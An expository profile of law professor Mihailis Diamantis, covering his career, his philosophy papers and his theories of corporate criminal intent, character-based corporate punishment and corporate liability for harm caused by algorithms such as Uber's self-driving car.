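# Mihailis Diamantis: a philosopher and lawyer on corporate crime and harm by algorithms

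## Education, legal practice and the move to Iowa

Mihailis E. Diamantis is a law professor at the University of Iowa and has a doctorate in philosophy. Most of his writing is about corporate crime, and most of that asks how a corporation, which has neither a body nor a brain, can commit a crime and deserve punishment for it. Since 2019 he has asked much the same question about harm that companies cause through algorithms. His university page, *Mihailis Diamantis*, lists his fields as corporate crime, law and technology, criminal justice and legal theory.

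According to his February 2026 CV, Diamantis graduated summa cum laude from Amherst College in 2004, in philosophy, mathematics and English. An earlier CV, Diamantis (2022), also lists college prizes for the best philosophy thesis and the best mathematics thesis. He earned his law degree from Yale in 2009 and held editorial posts on four of the school's journals, including symposium editor at the *Yale Law Journal*. His first law article, published in 2006, was on arbitration and transnational bankruptcy. His CV no longer lists it, and he has not written on the subject since.

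From 2009 to 2012 he was an associate at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, where he worked on white-collar criminal defence, alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside court) and attorney-client privilege, the rule that protects what a client tells a lawyer in confidence. The defence work seems related to his later scholarship, since the client in such cases is often a company that has to answer for what an employee did.

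Diamantis then clerked in 2012–13 for Alex Kozinski, at the time chief judge of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The two later wrote a book chapter on surveillance together. Diamantis spent the next three years at Columbia Law School, first as an Olin-Searle Fellow (2013–14) and then as an Associate in Law (2014–16). His first major article on corporate crime, *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), dates from his time there. In it he proposed that judges and juries should infer a corporation's state of mind from its acts and circumstances, much as they do with a human defendant.

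Iowa hired him in 2016 as an associate professor of law. He received tenure in June 2021, became a full professor the same year, and has held the Ben V. Willie Professorship in Excellence since 2023. He has also had a courtesy appointment in the philosophy department from the start. His December 2024 CV lists a second courtesy appointment, in finance, but his February 2026 CV does not. He spent a year as scholar in residence at the American Bar Foundation (2018–19) and has since visited Washington University's law school for a semester (2022), the philosophy school at Leeds on a fellowship (2023) and the University of Catania for a summer (2024).

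In the law school, Diamantis has taught corporate crimes, criminal law, foundations of corporate law, privacy law and technology, and philosophy of law. His philosophy courses are ethics, logic, philosophy of mind and philosophy of law. He is co-author, with J. Kelly Strader and John Anderson, of a casebook on white-collar crime, now in its fourth edition. He also co-directs a privacy laboratory and the university's Law and Philosophy programme.

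In 2024 he became a member of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics best known for its Restatements, orderly summaries of American common law that courts often follow. The institute's *Mihailis E. Diamantis* page lists his expertise as criminal law, white-collar crime, corporate law, privacy, and science and technology. Since 2025 he has co-edited the technology and business ethics section of the *Journal of Business Ethics*. He chaired the jurisprudence section of the Association of American Law Schools in 2019 and was the first chair of the Society for Business Ethics' diversity committee.

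### The doctorate in philosophy

Diamantis completed his doctorate in philosophy at New York University in 2018, two years after he started teaching law at Iowa. His NYU entry also includes research for Ronald Dworkin's *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), so he seems to have been working in the department while still at the law firm or earlier.

The dissertation is titled "Doing Responsibly". David Velleman chaired the committee, and the other members were Ned Block, a philosopher of mind, and Sharon Street, who works on the foundations of ethics. The dissertation's argument is not on public record, since the CVs list only the title and committee and there seems to be no abstract in circulation. In 2016 and 2017 Diamantis gave talks called "Picking Out Actions", "'Action' Without Action" and "Simulating Responsibility", which may have come out of the dissertation, though this is only a guess.

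Two papers from 2021 better show how Diamantis works as a philosopher. In the first, *Illusions of Affection* (Diamantis, 2021), he argued that no smell is really pleasant and no bodily sensation really painful. In an ordinary illusion, the world differs from the way it seems, as when two lines of equal length look unequal. In a "hyper-illusion", the way things seem differs from the way they seem to seem. On this account, a burn causes an experience of heat that is neither good nor bad in itself, but introspection misrepresents the experience as unpleasant.

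In one experiment, people sniffed the same compound twice and rated it as clearly more pleasant after reading "Cheddar Cheese" on a card than after reading "Body Odour". Patients with pain asymbolia report that a pinprick hurts but does not bother them. These cases make a good argument that a sensation can occur without its usual unpleasantness. They do not settle whether the unpleasantness belongs to introspection, and Diamantis claims only that the findings are consistent with his theory. He thanks Block, among others.

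The other paper, *The Moral Irrelevance of Constitutive Luck* (Diamantis, 2021), is closer to criminal law because it concerns character and blame. It addresses an old problem. People do not fully control their temperament, temperament affects how they act, and how they act affects the praise or blame they objectively deserve. Luck therefore seems to determine part of what each person deserves. Diamantis accepts all three premises but denies that the conclusion follows.

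He starts from a choice between two dice games. One pays $6 on a single face of a six-sided die, the other $60 on a single face of a sixty-sided die, and the expected winnings are $1 in both. Character, he argues, may work in the same way. Say that an unkind person has a probability *p* of doing the kind thing on some occasion and earns moral credit *m* for doing it. A kind person is *F* times as likely to do it, but since it comes easily the credit is only *m*/*F*. The kind person's expected credit is then

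(*F* × *p*) × (*m*/*F*) = *p* × *m*,

which is exactly what the unkind person can expect. Neither is the luckier, morally speaking.

The clear weakness in the argument is that the two sides come out equal only if credit shrinks in exact proportion to the ease of the act, and there is no obvious reason why it should. Diamantis recognizes this and replies that even if the proportion is only rough, luck in character makes less difference to moral standing than philosophers had feared. He also concedes that people with bad characters will in practice receive more blame and punishment, but says this bad luck doesn't change what they deserve. The gap between what a person's acts reveal and what the person is really like matters a good deal to anyone who thinks about punishment, and character has a large part in his theory of how to punish corporations.

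Diamantis's book *Law and Philosophy of the Corporate Person*, for Cambridge University Press, should bring together his training in philosophy and law. In February 2022 he expected it in 2023, but his CV of December 2024 still listed it for 2024 (Diamantis, 2024), and his CV of February 2026 lists it for 2026. Searches for the title found no Cambridge listing, so the book has probably not appeared, and for now readers have to piece together the whole theory from his articles. He presented the project at Iowa faculty workshops in 2020 and at Surrey and Leeds in 2023, and he has taught a law course under the same title.

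### A bank, an employee and a fraud

Understanding those articles requires some knowledge of law, which an invented case can introduce. A bank employee sells customers an investment by telling them they cannot lose money, which the employee knows is false. The bank earns a fee on every sale, the employee earns a bonus, and the customers lose their savings.

The bank is a legal person. Ripken (2019), in *Legal Theories of the Corporate Person*, defines a legal person as a subject of legal rights and duties, and points out that being human is neither necessary nor sufficient. A bank can own property, make contracts, sue, be sued by its customers and be prosecuted for crimes. Diamantis, in *Corporate Identity*, gives polluting the environment and mislabelling addictive medications as examples of what such "legal people" do. An algorithm is not a legal person, since it cannot own property, have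 legal duties or be a defendant.

Most crimes have two parts, an act and a culpable mental state, which lawyers call *mens rea*. Here the act is the false statement to the customer, and the mental state is the intent to deceive. If the employee had read in a head-office brochure that the investment was safe and believed it, the same statement would not be fraud. A jury works out a human defendant's mental state from what the person said and did. It is much less clear what a jury would work out about the bank, but the requirement still applies. According to the abstract of *Corporate Criminal Minds*, for the vast majority of crimes corporations "must, in some sense, have mental states".

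American courts get round the difficulty with the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". It attributes an employee's wrong, including the mental state, to the employer if the employee acted within the scope of the job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the employer. Selling investments is the employee's job and the sales brought in fees, so the bank is guilty of fraud along with its employee. The doctrine would not apply if the employee had cheated a neighbour over a used car at the weekend, which is outside the job, or had secretly moved customers' money into a private account, which was not meant to benefit the bank. Criminal courts took the doctrine from civil law, where an injured person sues for compensation, and most federal appeals courts, according to *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, apply it unchanged.

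Few people who write on the subject like the result. Thomas (2021), in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It's Too Narrow*, notes that a company can be convicted for virtually any crime of an employee, and that critics have complained of this for more than a century. The bank in the example would be guilty even if it had trained its staff well and forbidden this kind of sales talk. But the doctrine also fails to cover some crimes. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Erin Sheley on Corporate Crime and the Collective Negligence Standard* gives the case of an employee who commits sexual violence. The company is not liable because the employee did not mean to benefit it.

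A different gap arises when no single employee is guilty. Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, observed that corporations can spread information so thinly among their staff that nobody "knows" what matters. Suppose an analyst at the bank knows the investment is risky but never sees the sales script, while the sales staff read out the script and believe it. Customers lose their savings as before, but no employee has told a lie that could be attributed to the bank.

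Corporate Crime Reporter's *Columbia Law School Associate Mihailis Diamantis on Corporate Criminal Minds* describes a real case that Diamantis used in his Columbia years. In 1987 a ferry left Belgium with her bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 passengers. A court found the operating company "infected with the disease of sloppiness", but no individual employee had been sloppy enough for gross negligence, and the company escaped conviction for manslaughter. Thomas, who has written several articles with Diamantis, says that this second failing of the doctrine has received virtually no attention. That seems a little strong, given what Diamantis had published five years before.

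Respondeat superior is a form of vicarious liability, in which one party answers for another's wrong. If customers cheated by a bank employee sue the bank on this theory, they have to prove that the employee did wrong, but not that the bank itself did. This is why critics say that the criminal version punishes without fault. Respondeat superior is easy to confuse with two other kinds of liability, and the differences matter a great deal when algorithms are involved.

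Under strict liability, the customers would not have to prove that anyone was at fault. For instance, a statute might order banks to refund every loss on this type of investment, even if the sale was honest and the bank was careful. The customers would then need to show only that they lost money and that the loss came from such an investment.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, and the customers could sue the bank directly for it. Perhaps complaints about the employee had been piling up for a year and no manager had read them. The court would ask what a reasonably careful bank would have done about the complaints, and whether that would have prevented the losses. Because the claim concerns the bank's own conduct, the customers could win even if the employee had honestly believed the sales talk.

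Of the three, only vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer other than the bank, and the law has always assumed that wrongdoer is human. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*, on a later Diamantis paper, reports his worry that companies will escape liability as they shift work from employees to algorithms. If sales software had made the same false promise to the same customers, there would be no employee whose wrong respondeat superior could attribute to the bank.

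## How a corporation can have a mind and a character

Well before he wrote about software, Diamantis complained in *Corporate Criminal Minds* that respondeat superior convicts companies that look innocent and acquits companies that look guilty. His example of an innocent-looking company is Sun-Diamond Growers of California, whose in-house lobbyist defrauded it to make illegal payments to politician friends. In 1998 a federal appeals court upheld the company's conviction because the lobbyist could also have meant, "however befuddled", to serve its interests, though the judges remarked that the company looked "more like a victim than a perpetrator".

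Diamantis's example of a company that looked guilty but escaped conviction is the operator of the ferry that capsized in 1987. It escaped because no single employee had been grossly negligent. He attributes both results to the growth of companies. In a small firm, a court could find out what one of the few people in charge intended and treat that as the firm's intention. In a very large firm, each employee may contribute so little that nobody has done or thought anything wrong.

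### Adding up what employees know

A minority of American courts handle cases like the ferry one by adding together what different employees know. The leading decision is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Federal law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 within fifteen days, and a wilful failure could be a felony. On thirty-one occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena. McDonough and two former head tellers were not convicted, but the jury found the bank guilty on thirty-one counts.

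The trial judge had told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew on the job. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The appeals court approved this instruction because large companies routinely divide knowledge into compartments.

The facts in the First Circuit opinion differ from Diamantis's account, in which separate tellers cashed separate cheques and the employees who knew the reporting rule did not know about the transactions. According to the opinion, one teller took all the cheques together, and the head tellers knew about both McDonough's withdrawals and the duty to report them. A former teller testified that one head teller had chosen not to file on one occasion because McDonough was "a good customer". Ordinary respondeat superior might therefore have been enough to convict the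 bank, so the ferry case is a better example of a crime with no guilty employee.

Diamantis has a more general objection to adding up employees' mental states. Knowledge can be added up because whatever people know is true, so no two pieces of it conflict. Beliefs can conflict, and the doctrine gives a court no way to decide what a company believes when its employees disagree. Intentions are even harder to add up. Suppose two tellers each intentionally cash a $5,500 cheque for the same customer. It is unclear whether the bank intended to pay out $11,000 or intended to pay out $5,500 twice, and guilt may depend on the answer. The federal criminal code has more than a hundred terms and combinations of terms for mental states, and the doctrine works for hardly any of them.

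He also rejects the rule in the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute, that a company is liable for what its board or senior managers authorize. This rule protects the company from liability for clerks who act on their own, but it rewards companies that keep their directors uninformed.

### Inferring what a company intended

Diamantis's own argument starts from the fact that courts already say companies make contracts, buy property and commit crimes, all of which imply a state of mind. A judge therefore does not have to decide whether a company really has a mind. It has one within the legal fiction, and the difficulty is finding out what is in it.

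Jurors have the same difficulty with people. A prosecutor cannot show them an intention the way she can show them fingerprints on a gun, and the defendant has every reason to lie about it. Courts have long let jurors infer intent from conduct and circumstances. In one Illinois case, the jury could infer an intent to disable the victim permanently from the use of a bottle, the lack of warning and the force of the blow.

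Much of the argument then depends on a claim from psychology, that people tend to see a tightly knit group as one thing. Psychologists call this quality of a group "entitativity". Companies have a good deal of it, since their members work towards a common goal. Once people see a group this way, they explain its behaviour by what it wants, believes and intends. Diamantis draws heavily on the psychologist Bertram Malle, who described a 2010 experiment in which people inferred intentions at similar rates and speeds for groups and individuals.

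Diamantis's remaining premise is that a criminal conviction expresses public condemnation in a way that an award of damages does not. A person who picks up someone else's bag by mistake causes the same loss as a thief, but only the thief deserves condemnation. Because criminal law is meant to express blame, he thinks it should follow the way people actually blame. He concludes that jurors should look at the company as a whole and infer the state of mind that best explains what it did in the circumstances. He calls this the inferential approach.

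It would need little new procedure. California judges already have to tell jurors to treat a corporation like a natural person, and courts could then give New York's standard instruction on intent with few changes. In the ferry case, the prosecution would say that a company whose business was running ferries sent one to sea with its bow doors open. The defence might point to redundant safety checks or a record of disciplining careless staff, but this company had little such evidence. In the Sun-Diamond case, jurors could consider that the lobbyist had cheated the company and that it gained nothing, and infer that it never intended a bribe.

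The Bank of New England trial offers some support here, more than Diamantis claims. The judge told jurors they could also find that the bank had acted wilfully if its failure to report came from "flagrant organizational indifference". They were to consider how the bank had informed its staff of the law, whether it checked that they complied, and how it responded to warnings. This is close to an inference about the bank as a whole, and the First Circuit upheld the instruction.

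A company has no eyes or ears, so deciding what it *knows* needs some extra explanation. Jurors will assume that a person heard a loud bang nearby. Diamantis suggests that they might likewise assume a company knows any generally available fact that is important to its survival. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge* he also considers incentives. A company will spend too much on compliance, meaning its internal efforts to obey the law, if the law counts it as knowing too much, and too little if the law counts it as knowing too little. In the case of the invented bank, whose analyst knew the investment was risky while its sales staff did not, jurors using the inferential approach would ask what the bank did with the analyst's work before it issued the sales script.

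Caroline Bradley, reviewing the article before publication, found the argument "elegant in its simplicity". In *Corporate Intent and Corporate Crime* (2016), she asked why the law would behave differently if people blame companies much as they blame each other. One reason is that people may be bad at judging companies. A jury's inference about a human defendant is right or wrong, because the defendant really did have some intention. Diamantis regards corporate minds as a useful pretence, so an inference about a company can only match public feeling, which may be biased. Diamantis himself noted in *Clockwork Corporations* (2018) that evidence from civil trials suggests jurors treat companies more harshly than people. He also concedes that explicit rules for drawing these inferences will probably never exist. Jurors manage without such rules when they try people, but a crude rule would give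 companies more help than his approach does in knowing beforehand what will count as intent.

### The average company and the company's ethos

William Laufer, who later wrote with Diamantis on corporate crime, had already looked at the company as a whole. In 1994 he proposed that courts compare the defendant with an average company of similar size, complexity, function and structure. The court would ask what state of mind such a company would have if it did the same illegal thing in the same circumstances. Unlike adding up, the test works for any mental state. But a court can apply it only if it already knows what average companies think, and Diamantis points out that a theory of corporate minds should supply that knowledge. The objection seems right, though it makes the two tests less like rivals, because jurors could use Diamantis's kind of inference to decide what the average company would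 have intended.

Pamela Bucy's 1991 test is whether the company's ethos encouraged its people to commit the crime. The evidence would include the company's hierarchy, goals, staff training and pay, and how it dealt with earlier offences. Australia's criminal code includes a version of the test. Diamantis objects that the test covers only intent, not other mental states, and that part of it is circular. For example, Bucy would consider whether poor communication inside the company is accidental or planned, but a plan is already an intention.

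His main objection is that an ethos is more like a character than an intention. A decent person can commit a crime on purpose, and a person of bad character can do harm by accident. Bucy discusses a pharmacy company that kept filing faulty claims with Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Two employees falsified the rejected forms and resubmitted them without instructions from their superiors. Bucy counts the history of faulty claims as evidence of the company's intent, but Diamantis thinks it suggests that the company was stupid rather than criminal.

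The federal rules of evidence support Diamantis, since they forbid using character to prove that someone acted in character on a particular occasion. Yet his list of things jurors might consider includes a history of similar conduct, and in the ferry case he relies on the company's sloppy record. He can partly defend this, because the same rules allow evidence of other conduct to show intent or the absence of a mistake. On that basis the First Circuit let jurors consider what the Bank of New England did after the period of the charges. In practice, a jury may find it hard to use such evidence only for those purposes and not as proof of character.

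### What a company does and what it thinks

The 2016 article assumed that there is some way to tell what a company has done. Diamantis (2020) took up that question in *The Body Corporate* and found that courts use one doctrine, respondeat superior, to settle two different questions. In a bribery case, they use it to decide both whether the company paid the official and whether it had a corrupt motive. With a human defendant, a witness or a video may prove the payment, but the motive has to be inferred.

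American criminal courts once treated employees' acts and their mental states differently. At first they attributed only the acts to a company, so it could commit only offences with no mental element. In 1909, in the case of a railroad convicted of giving illegal shipping discounts, the Supreme Court held that employees' knowledge and intent could count as the company's too. It relied mostly on public policy. Diamantis says that lawyers and scholars have since overlooked the difference.

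The difference between acts and mental states matters because someone can cause harm without being to blame for it. Suppose someone trips over an extension cord. Whoever put it there caused the fall, but is to blame only if they knew, or should have known, that people would walk past. Diamantis agrees with most critics that respondeat superior is too broad as a test of blame, since it gives the company the guilty mind of any employee. But he thinks it is too narrow as a test of what the company did, because it leaves out harm that several employees cause together without realizing it, and harm that comes from the company's internal systems. It also leaves out harm caused by algorithms, which he discusses in other articles.

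Diamantis calls whatever acts on a company's behalf the "body corporate", and he would include in it all "aspects, mechanisms, and features of a corporation that cause harm". A company would still need a guilty state of mind to be convicted. Under this view, the lobbyist's payments would count as Sun-Diamond's own acts, but the company would not have been convicted, because it did not intend them.

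Diamantis admits in a footnote that his definition is, strictly speaking, circular. He explains a company's acts by its body, and its body by what the company causes. This does little harm with a company's own staff and offices, but it is more serious with outside contractors and bought-in equipment, because the dispute there is about whether they are part of the company.

### Reforming companies instead of fining them

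Diamantis thinks punishment should be based entirely on a corporation's character, although he rejects character as a test of guilt. The title *Clockwork Corporations* alludes to Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which the state forcibly reforms a violent criminal. Burgess saw this as an assault on human dignity. Diamantis argues that the objection does not apply to companies because they have no such dignity.

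He first tries to show that the usual aims of punishment work badly for companies. Deterrence theory holds that a fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, should exceed the profit from the crime. If the invented bank makes $10 million from its fraud and has a one in ten chance of getting caught, the fine has to be more than $100 million to make the fraud unprofitable on average. But a fine that large falls on shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong. Retribution, or giving wrongdoers the punishment they deserve, also calls for very severe penalties. Diamantis cites estimates that white-collar crime costs the United States between $300 billion and $660 billion a year, while all other crime costs about $15 billion.

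The severity has kept companies out of court. In the early 2000s the prosecution of Arthur Andersen, one of the largest American accounting firms, put it out of business. Prosecutors have since relied more on deferred prosecution agreements, in which they postpone a trial in exchange for promises that often include internal reforms. Diamantis reports that fewer than 0.03% of companies faced prosecution over a quarter of a century, while 8.6% of American adults have a felony conviction. The comparison is rough, since it compares prosecutions in one period with convictions over a lifetime. He also accepts that companies may commit fewer crimes, though he doubts it.

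He would take reform away from prosecutors and make it the only punishment. A judge would look for whatever in the company led to the crime and order the company to change it. At the invented bank, the cause might be the bonus on every sale. He would abolish fines, debarment from government contracts, the loss of licences and penalties aimed at reputation. A company that had already fired its one rogue employee might need no punishment.

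One objection is that other companies may be more willing to risk committing crimes if they expect a court to reform them instead of fining them. Diamantis replies that preventing crime does not necessarily require deterring it. This reply is more convincing for the company on trial than for its competitors, although a court-ordered overhaul could be unpleasant enough to deter some of them.

### The critics and the replies

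The *Iowa Law Review* published three responses. One was by John Hasnas, a professor of business and law at Georgetown who had argued in 2009 that courts should abolish corporate criminal liability. In *Clockwork Corporations: A Valiant Effort to Do the Impossible*, Hasnas (2018) wrote that Diamantis had done the best possible job of trying to find the proper punishment for a company as a collective, but that this cannot be done. He thought Diamantis had actually described a form of regulation.

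The reply, *Duck-Rabbit*, is named after a drawing that can look like either animal. Diamantis (2018) largely accepts Hasnas's view of the theory but says that it is punishment as well, and counts this as a strength. This does not fully answer the objection, because a company with dangerous incentives needs reform whether or not it has committed a crime, while a company that has committed one may not need reform. If only the need for reform matters, it is unclear why a court should have to convict anyone first. Diamantis offers an answer in his 2016 article, where he argues that conviction condemns wrongdoing in a way that civil liability cannot. But this reason for convicting companies has little to do with their character.

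Miriam Baer, another scholar of corporate crime, also wanted a more regulatory approach and objected that character theory was so openly punitive. Diamantis (2019), in *From Here to There*, answered that the theory may be the most promising way to reach the system Baer wants. Legislators who would never abolish corporate criminal liability might still agree to change the sentences. This practical argument fits his preference for working within existing law.

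Matthew Caulfield and Laufer were friendlier to the basic idea. In their summary of the debate, *Assessing Corporate Character as a Basis for Criminal Sentencing* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), they call it fresh in a field that has shown little imagination. But they complained that Diamantis did not take seriously the roots of character theory in virtue ethics. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, is concerned with what it is to be good and not merely with which acts have good results. Diamantis had defended reform by its results, mainly less crime at a lower social cost. In *Looking Glass*, Diamantis conceded the point, explained that the original framing had been strategic, and sketched an approach closer to virtue ethics.

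### Corporate virtue and vice

He has worked on that approach since. In *The Law's Missing Account of Corporate Character*, Diamantis (2019) argued that the law has doctrines for what companies do and think but none for their character, even though people constantly call companies honest or deceitful. He gave examples from civil, criminal and constitutional law where such a doctrine would be useful.

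The latest version is *Corporate Virtue and Vice*, a book chapter he posted in August 2026. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Diamantis on Corporate Virtue and Vice* (2026), a company can have traits such as dishonesty as well as commit single acts such as lying, and such traits produce predictable patterns of behaviour. Whether a trait is a virtue or a vice depends on the company's purpose and on whether its internal workings reliably serve that purpose. Diamantis blames the usual focus on single acts for familiar problems, including repeat offending and managers who think only of the short term.

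This goes well beyond sentencing and makes the theory depend on what a company is for. If a bank's purpose is profit, a sales department that reliably gets away with fraud serves that purpose well. To call that department vicious, Diamantis needs the bank to have a purpose that successful fraud would not serve. His forthcoming article on Aristotle and corporate purpose may supply one.

Courts have cited Diamantis's wider work a few times. According to his CV, two 2023 rulings by the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about company law, cite his chapter *How to Read a Corporation's Mind*. The CV also lists a 2020 ruling by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the south-east, that cites *Successor Identity*, his article on when a company should answer for the crimes of one it has replaced. The CV does not specify what point each citation supported. The Delaware court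 does not try crimes, so its rulings did not adopt his test for criminal intent. The CV lists no court citation of *Corporate Criminal Minds* itself.

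## When an algorithm's conduct counts as the corporation's

In the ferry and bank cases, people did the company's work, but software was driving when a self-driving test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in March 2018. A monitor sat behind the wheel but seems to have been looking down. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

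In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis (2021) uses her death to introduce the algorithmic accountability gap. In law, only a person can commit the act or have the culpable state of mind that most liability requires. The software was not a person, the monitor was not driving, and the law had no settled way to treat Uber as the driver.

The example is less clear than that because the monitor worked for Uber and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, so Uber might have been liable for her conduct under ordinary respondeat superior. Diamantis points out that people who watch a self-driving car predictably lose attention. That is a good reason to think Uber was careless to rely on a human monitor, but a court could consider that carelessness under ordinary negligence. The gap is clearer in another of his examples, trading software that learns to manipulate share prices without anyone intending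 it.

Diamantis accepts that current law can deal with some harm by algorithms. When sellers of posters on Amazon programmed their software to match each other's prices, American prosecutors had no trouble bringing charges, because people had designed the programs to collude. But with machine learning, programmers set a goal and supply test cases, and the software adjusts itself. The software can do harm even if everyone involved was careful. Any mistake may lie with an outside supplier, or with a team in which no one person's work was enough to cause the harm.

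Product liability, under which a manufacturer is liable for defects without proof of fault, doesn't close the gap either. A bank's in-house lending software is not a product for sale, and product liability is only civil. Diamantis adds that bystanders like Herzberg generally cannot sue. This is his weakest point, because he relies on a 1965 summary of the law and most states now allow such claims.

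### The case against making the algorithm a person

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Later that year Diamantis argued against the idea with Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and Thomas Grant, an international lawyer. They agreed that it was possible, because legal personhood is a fiction that lawmakers can extend to anything, even a river, with whatever rights and duties they choose. The three therefore asked the practical question of whether the change would help the people the law already protects.

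They thought it would mostly help people who wanted to avoid liability. As a warning, they cited the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up as a separate legal entity and used to try to corner the world tin market. The price collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts, and the English courts did not let its creditors recover the money from the states. A robot's victims could end up in the same position. The robot might have no money, and a court cannot jail it. Courts can hold a company's owners liable for its obligations, but they rarely do, and a robot might have nobody behind it to hold liable.

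In his 2021 article Diamantis adds that rights usually follow responsibilities. He doubts that the lawyers who first made corporations legal persons could have predicted today's conflicts over corporate religious freedom and political speech.

Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that deny AI legal personhood. A 2026 proposal for "algorithmic corporations" would instead make AI systems corporations. Victims would have someone to sue, but the Tin Council problem would remain unless the law also required the new corporation to hold enough money or insurance to pay them. Diamantis avoids the problem by treating the software's conduct as that of the company that already runs it.

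### What a company's systems know and decide

Diamantis began with the company's state of mind, although he later called the question of its acts "logically prior". *The Extended Corporate Mind* (Diamantis 2020) draws on the extended mind thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. On this view, if a man with a failing memory relies on a notebook of addresses as other people rely on recall, the notebook is part of his mind. Companies store information on servers and leave many decisions to automated systems. Diamantis argues that the law must therefore sometimes treat a company as if it "knows" what is on its servers and "intends" what its systems decide.

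Without limits, the claim would imply that a company knows the contents of every forgotten file it owns. One limit comes from the thesis itself, which covers only systems that sufficiently assist thought, for example by helping with recall or improving decisions. An archive that no person or program consults would not qualify. Another limit is that the algorithm must do a job that an employee would otherwise do. In a summary of the article for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Diamantis gives the basic rule that a company using algorithms in employees' roles has the same mental states as a company that behaves in the same way through employees.

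Suppose a fund's software reads confidential documents on the fund's server and then buys shares just before a takeover. If a human trader had done the same, a jury would readily infer that the fund knew it was using inside information. Under the rule, the jury can also infer this when software does it.

The rule does not always help the victim. A lender's software might turn down more applicants of one race for reasons that could be commercial. The same pattern of rejections by human loan officers would not by itself prove a purpose to discriminate, so it would not prove one when software makes the decisions.

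The comparison with employees is less useful when no employee could have done the same thing. Some programs make thousands of trades a second, and it is hard to say what state of mind a human trader would have had while doing that.

Applying the extended mind thesis to a company also raises a philosophical difficulty, because there must be a mind to extend, and the obvious candidates are the minds of the employees, whom the software is replacing. Diamantis can answer this because he would infer a company's state of mind from its conduct as a whole, as he proposed in 2016. His 2021 article describes that proposal as a method for inferring mental states from patterns of harmful conduct, whether people or algorithms caused the harm. The extended mind thesis then explains why the software should be considered, but the answer depends mostly on the inference.

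*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) tries to make the idea measurable. It scores a company's knowledge of a fact by how much computing it takes to get the answer from the company's systems and how often those systems are wrong. If the score passes a threshold, the company counts as knowing the fact. A firm-wide index measures the company's general capacity to know things. The paper matches these measures to the existing legal standards of actual knowledge, constructive knowledge (what the company should have known), wilful blindness and recklessness.

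Scores like these would make results easier to predict, but someone still has to choose the threshold. A company that knows the threshold also has a reason to make awkward facts hard to find, though the standard for wilful blindness may catch the worst cases of this. The scores also measure only knowledge, while many serious crimes require intent.

### Control and benefit

In the 2021 article, Diamantis argues that employees' acts count as the company's because the company controls its employees and benefits from their work, and that both reasons apply to software. Under his beneficial-control account, an algorithm's conduct is the company's act if the company substantially controls the algorithm and claims substantial benefits from it. The algorithm is then part of the corporation, much as a hand is part of a person, rather than a separate agent.

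Control here means the power to prevent harm. Signs of control are the power to design the algorithm, modify it, override its decisions and shut it down. No single power is decisive, and a company can hold one indirectly, for instance by having enough influence over a supplier. Diamantis gives no similar list for benefit.

Diamantis requires both control and benefit because either test alone would cover too much. A social media company controls its platform, but he thinks it unfair to blame the company automatically when a user sends offensive messages or steals someone's identity. If benefit were the only test, Google's users might have to answer for its wrongs while its owner, Alphabet, would not. Some economists think search is worth $17,500 to the average user, while estimates of what Google earns from each user run from about $10 to $359.

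The control condition puts pressure on the company that can make the algorithm safer. The benefit condition is meant to make liability fair, since the shareholders and employees who bear its cost also gain when the company does well.

The social media example raises a problem that Diamantis does not resolve. He says the company escapes responsibility if it does not profit from the illegal use. Elsewhere, his test is whether the company benefits from the algorithm in general, and social media companies profit from their platforms. If the benefit had to come from the harmful use, Uber would escape responsibility too, since it gained nothing from hitting a pedestrian. A better explanation may be that the user, not the algorithm, did the harm. That would not excuse the company if its own recommendations had spread the offensive messages.

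On Diamantis's reading, Uber clearly meets the test, so driving into Herzberg legally counts as Uber's own conduct. Uber designed, monitored and modified the software, could override it, and expected to profit from it.

The death of Wanda Holbrook is a harder case. In 2015 a robot at a Michigan car-parts plant entered an area where it should not have been and killed her. Her employer, Ventra Ionia, benefited from the robot but does not seem to have designed it, and may not have been able to change or stop it. Her husband sued five robotics companies. Diamantis suggests that the defendant could be the company that designed or made the robot, or any company able to monitor, update and shut it down. If no company had those powers, her husband could sue Ventra Ionia under ordinary respondeat superior, because one of its employees had authorized a robot without essential safeguards.

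But Diamantis does not ask whether a manufacturer that has already been paid still claims a substantial benefit from the robot. If it does not, one company has the control and another has the benefit, and neither meets the test. This could happen often, because by his count an algorithm's designer, owner, user, hardware supplier and maintainer may be five different companies. More than one may be liable, and he gives no rule for dividing the loss.

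He admits that "substantial" is vague and that collecting the evidence will be expensive. But he argues that companies would find ways around a precise rule, such as a fixed dollar amount of benefit, and that technology would soon make it obsolete. That seems right, but companies can also plan around a vague test by splitting up control. The expense is a particular problem for victims, because companies hold most of the evidence.

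### Fault, and algorithms that nobody controls

Diamantis's test covers only acts, so a prosecutor or victim must still show whatever fault the law requires before a company is liable. This limit lets him answer the complaint that the test is too broad. The test would be unfair as a complete theory of blame, since even the most careful company would be blamed for everything its software did. He would pair it with a better account of corporate fault, such as Laufer's average company, Bucy's corporate ethos or his own inferential approach.

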